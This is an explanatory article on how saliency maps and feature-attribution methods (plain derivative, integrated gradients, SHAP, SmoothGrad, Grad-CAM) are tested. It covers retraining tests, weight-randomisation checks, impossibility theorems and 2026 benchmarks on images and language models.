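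They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four were informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, so an ordinary deletion test would have made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all twelve uninformative inputs were gone.

The difference was just as large on photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed from images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network classified only 0.5% of them correctly. A retrained network reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on undamaged images.

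The table gives the accuracy (%) after removing the top 90% of pixels and retraining, so lower numbers are better. Guided backpropagation computes the derivative but sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The edge filter marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
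| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain derivative | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The plain derivative did worse than a random ranking on all three collections. The derivatives in this table are signed, so a pixel with a large negative derivative counts as unimportant. When Hooker and colleagues squared the derivatives, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, the result was slightly better than chance. This is the fairer result for Simonyan's sensitivity maps, because they use absolute values.

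SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. These correspond to the classical mean, root mean square and standard deviation of the slopes, with the last two squared, but they are calculated over copies of one image instead of over the cases in a data set. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than chance here, and on Birdsnap the retrained network still reached 65.02%. Hooker and colleagues leave open why squaring before averaging helps so much. A likely reason is that the derivatives change sign from copy to copy and so cancel in an average, as the slopes for $x_1$ do in the worked network. This would also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad perform alike, since they are identical when the mean is zero.

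Remove-and-retrain has its own weaknesses. The retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and it can make up for a lost input with one that the first network ignored. For example, if height is recorded in both centimetres and inches, a network that relied on centimetres can be retrained to use inches. Neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information. Removing pixels according to a speckled map leaves scattered gaps, many of which a new network can fill in from their neighbours, whereas a smooth map leads to the removal of whole patches, which are harder to fill in.

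Later experiments support this suspicion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) had also found that Grad-CAM was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and that integrated gradients did poorly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this test and a related one, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

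The test also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 damaged data sets, including some that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

### Replacing the trained weights

A map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They compared the new maps with the originals by rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. A map that hardly changes can't help anyone find faults in the trained network.

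In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain derivative and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed practically the same even when all the weights were random.

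Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The rank correlation between signed maps from before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the new maps. Both methods multiply by the input, so the photograph remains visible in their maps. For a linear network with random weights, the derivative is white noise, while integrated gradients give a noisy copy of the photograph.

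Guided backpropagation maps resemble the output of an edge detector. People expect an explanation of "bird" to show the outline of a bird, so a map of edges looks right to them whether or not the network used those edges. Guided backpropagation can therefore produce clearer pictures than the derivative, even though it fails the test that the derivative passes.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights. If we change the second output weight of the worked network from −1 to +1, the derivatives at (0.5, 0.5) change from −1.21 and 0.97 to 1.93 and −0.61, so the derivative passes easily. It would also pass if we reversed its ranking of the inputs. The deletion test instead measures whether destroying the top-ranked inputs lowers the output, and the original derivatives scored below chance on it.

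Failing the random-weights test isn't always conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. The paper used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Both the plain derivative and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer either method over the other.

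### What attributions can't show about small changes

Integrated gradients and SHAP have mathematical properties that the plain derivative lacks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) tabulates such properties and lists completeness (attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) for integrated gradients but not for the plain derivative. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that completeness can be a disadvantage.

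Their theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when the network's function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

Two networks with a single input show the problem:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$$

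Both networks output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give the input an attribution of 1 in both networks at $x = 1$. The derivative distinguishes them, because at that point it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. If $x$ is an applicant's income and the output is the chance of getting a loan, a slightly higher income raises that chance under $f$ and lowers it under $g$.

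The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near a case. If the class of networks can represent piecewise linear functions and the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of the case, then for each behaviour and each attribution value there is a network that has both. When a user tries to infer from the attribution which of two behaviours a network has, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours therefore add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

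An attribution of zero likewise doesn't indicate how small changes to an input affect the output. In the worked network, with (−0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, $x_1$ has an attribution of zero at (0.5, 0.5), although the derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is −1.21 there.

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues address this first with a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ follows a standard normal distribution. They calculate that at $x = 1$ the attribution and the slope have different signs for between 25% and 50% of the functions. However, their stated condition on the baseline doesn't guarantee this result. For $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the condition, the signs differ for only 2% of the functions. The result holds if the baseline values average zero.

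Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. In 20 test cases per collection, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all experiments. The derivative, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near a case) did much better on some tables. On images, every method was close to chance.

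Simple local measures can therefore show whether a tiny increase in an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output is practically flat in that input, which integrated gradients and SHAP in general can't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the derivative always detects correctly whether the output is practically flat if the change in the input is small enough. For larger changes it can fail, as it does for the saturated network $y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$.

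The reliable way to learn the effect of a larger change is to run the network on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and we want to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with a probability of over 90% and no false alarms. For a single input, their formula gives a probability of 92% with five runs.

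These findings show that integrated gradients are no substitute for a slope, although people often read them as one. They don't show that the method fails at its intended purpose, which is to divide up the difference in output between a case and its baseline.

### Planted features

Researchers can test a method on data they built themselves, where they know which features are informative. The plain derivative did well on one such test, the images with a digit and a shape. *Feature salience* (2026) used watermarks and changes in lightness to test deconvolution, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP. The paper's conclusion, stated in its full title, is that the explanations follow how much a feature stands out, not how informative it is for the task. The paper did not test the plain derivative.

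For tabular data, a researcher can write down the formula that produces the output, but the correct attribution still depends on how attribution is defined. *XAI-Units* (2025) defines it relative to a baseline. For $y = 3x$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the correct attribution is 6. The derivative gives the slope, 3, which counts as wrong under this definition.

Other design choices also limit what these comparisons can show. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that some tests provide only one ranking for the whole data set, which can't show whether an explanation of a single case is right. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME after converting their attributions to absolute shares. This puts them on a common scale but discards the signs, so the comparison can't measure whether a method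 distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Diabetes and lung ultrasound

A network with few inputs can be retrained quickly enough to check an importance ranking directly. Miao and Matveev calculated Sobol indices for their diabetes network from 65,536 sample points, and glucose, body mass index and age were the most important of the eight inputs. A new network trained on these three and insulin classified about 80% of the test patients correctly, compared with 82.5% for the network with all eight inputs and 69% for one trained on the other four. The indices therefore separated the four more useful inputs from the four less useful ones, but this comparison doesn't test the order within each group.

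On lung ultrasound images, they compared Grad-CAM with activation maximisation. They did not test it against the pixel sensitivity maps they had drawn for ordinary photographs. Activation maximisation changes an image step by step to raise a chosen output $a$ while keeping the image smooth:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t}$$

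Here $R$ measures how rough the image is, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ set the step sizes. The method uses the same derivative as a sensitivity map but follows it over many steps.

The network distinguished COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs with 94% accuracy on the training images. Activation maximisation showed features that doctors look for, such as vertical streaks called B-lines for COVID-19 and evenly spaced horizontal lines for healthy lungs. Grad-CAM marked broader areas, and Miao and Matveev concluded that activation maximisation captured the features better.

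Miao and Matveev reached this conclusion by eye, without a numerical score, and Adebayo and colleagues' results show that such judgements can be unreliable. The two methods also show different things, since Grad-CAM marks the parts of the existing image that support a class, whereas activation maximisation shows what would raise the score for that class. Activation maximisation also brightened the borders of the ultrasound images, which resemble B-lines. Miao and Matveev suggest that the network may make mistakes because of this resemblance, and they could test this by cropping the borders.

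### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent tests on images give the plain derivative low scores. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes a measure called µFidelity, which blanks out random groups of pixels and correlates the fall in the output with each group's total attribution. For one vision transformer, the scores include:

| Map | µFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain derivative | 0.025 |
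| Grad-CAM | 0.042 |
| Fixed map that favours the centre | 0.112 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.126 |
| RISE (covers many random parts of the image) | 0.175 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 0.217 |

The derivative and Grad-CAM scored worse than a map that doesn't depend on the network and gives the most weight to the centre of the picture, where photographers usually put the subject. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which may explain its low score here. RISE and occlusion probably benefit because the test, like both methods, covers pixels and records the output.

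*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes a method with a similar advantage. It learns a mask for each image to find pixels that are enough to preserve the output. This is close to what an insertion test measures, since that test starts with a grey image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. On another vision transformer, the mask method beat gradient times input by 43 points in a deletion test, and SmoothGrad and integrated gradients by about 27. In the insertion test, the gaps were 46 and 29 points, while several newer methods trailed by only 8 to 10.

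For language models, most tests mask the top-ranked tokens (words or parts of words) and record how the output changes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes the plain derivative in such a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using factual knowledge, reading comprehension and sentiment tasks. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words picked by integrated gradients greatly reduced accuracy on HateXplain, a collection of hate speech, but that integrated gradients concentrated on a few explicitly toxic words and missed others that mattered in context. The paper's own method ranked first or second throughout.

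*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests on text can also give a method a better score just because the altered text keeps more information. Suppose a test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. If a method gives every word an attribution of 0.9, the test keeps most of the text and preserves the prediction, even though the method hasn't ranked any word above another. The paper therefore compares methods at the same amount of retained information.

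### Which method leads on which test

| Test | Best results | Plain derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (2015) | relevance propagation | last of three, once below chance |
| Remove and retrain (2018) | SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | below chance with signs, slightly above without |
| Random weights (2018) | plain derivative, Grad-CAM | passes |
| Several objects, one informative (2021) | plain derivative, guided backpropagation | passes |
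| Effect of small changes (2022) | derivative, SmoothGrad and LIME on some tables, none on images | well above chance on some tables |
| µFidelity (2026) | occlusion, ahead of RISE and SmoothGrad | below a fixed map of the centre |

No method is best on every test. Grad-CAM passes the random-weights test and does well when networks are retrained on CIFAR-10, but it scores near the bottom on a vision transformer. SmoothGrad did worse than chance with retraining, yet its µFidelity is five times that of the plain derivative. Guided backpropagation passes or fails the random-weights test depending on the images.

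The results for the plain derivative are more consistent. It does well when the test concerns the network's weights or the effect of a small change, and badly when the test destroys large parts of an image, whether or not the network is retrained. Covering patches of a photograph and recording the output is therefore a better way to find which region a prediction depends on, while the derivative is better suited to questions about small changes.
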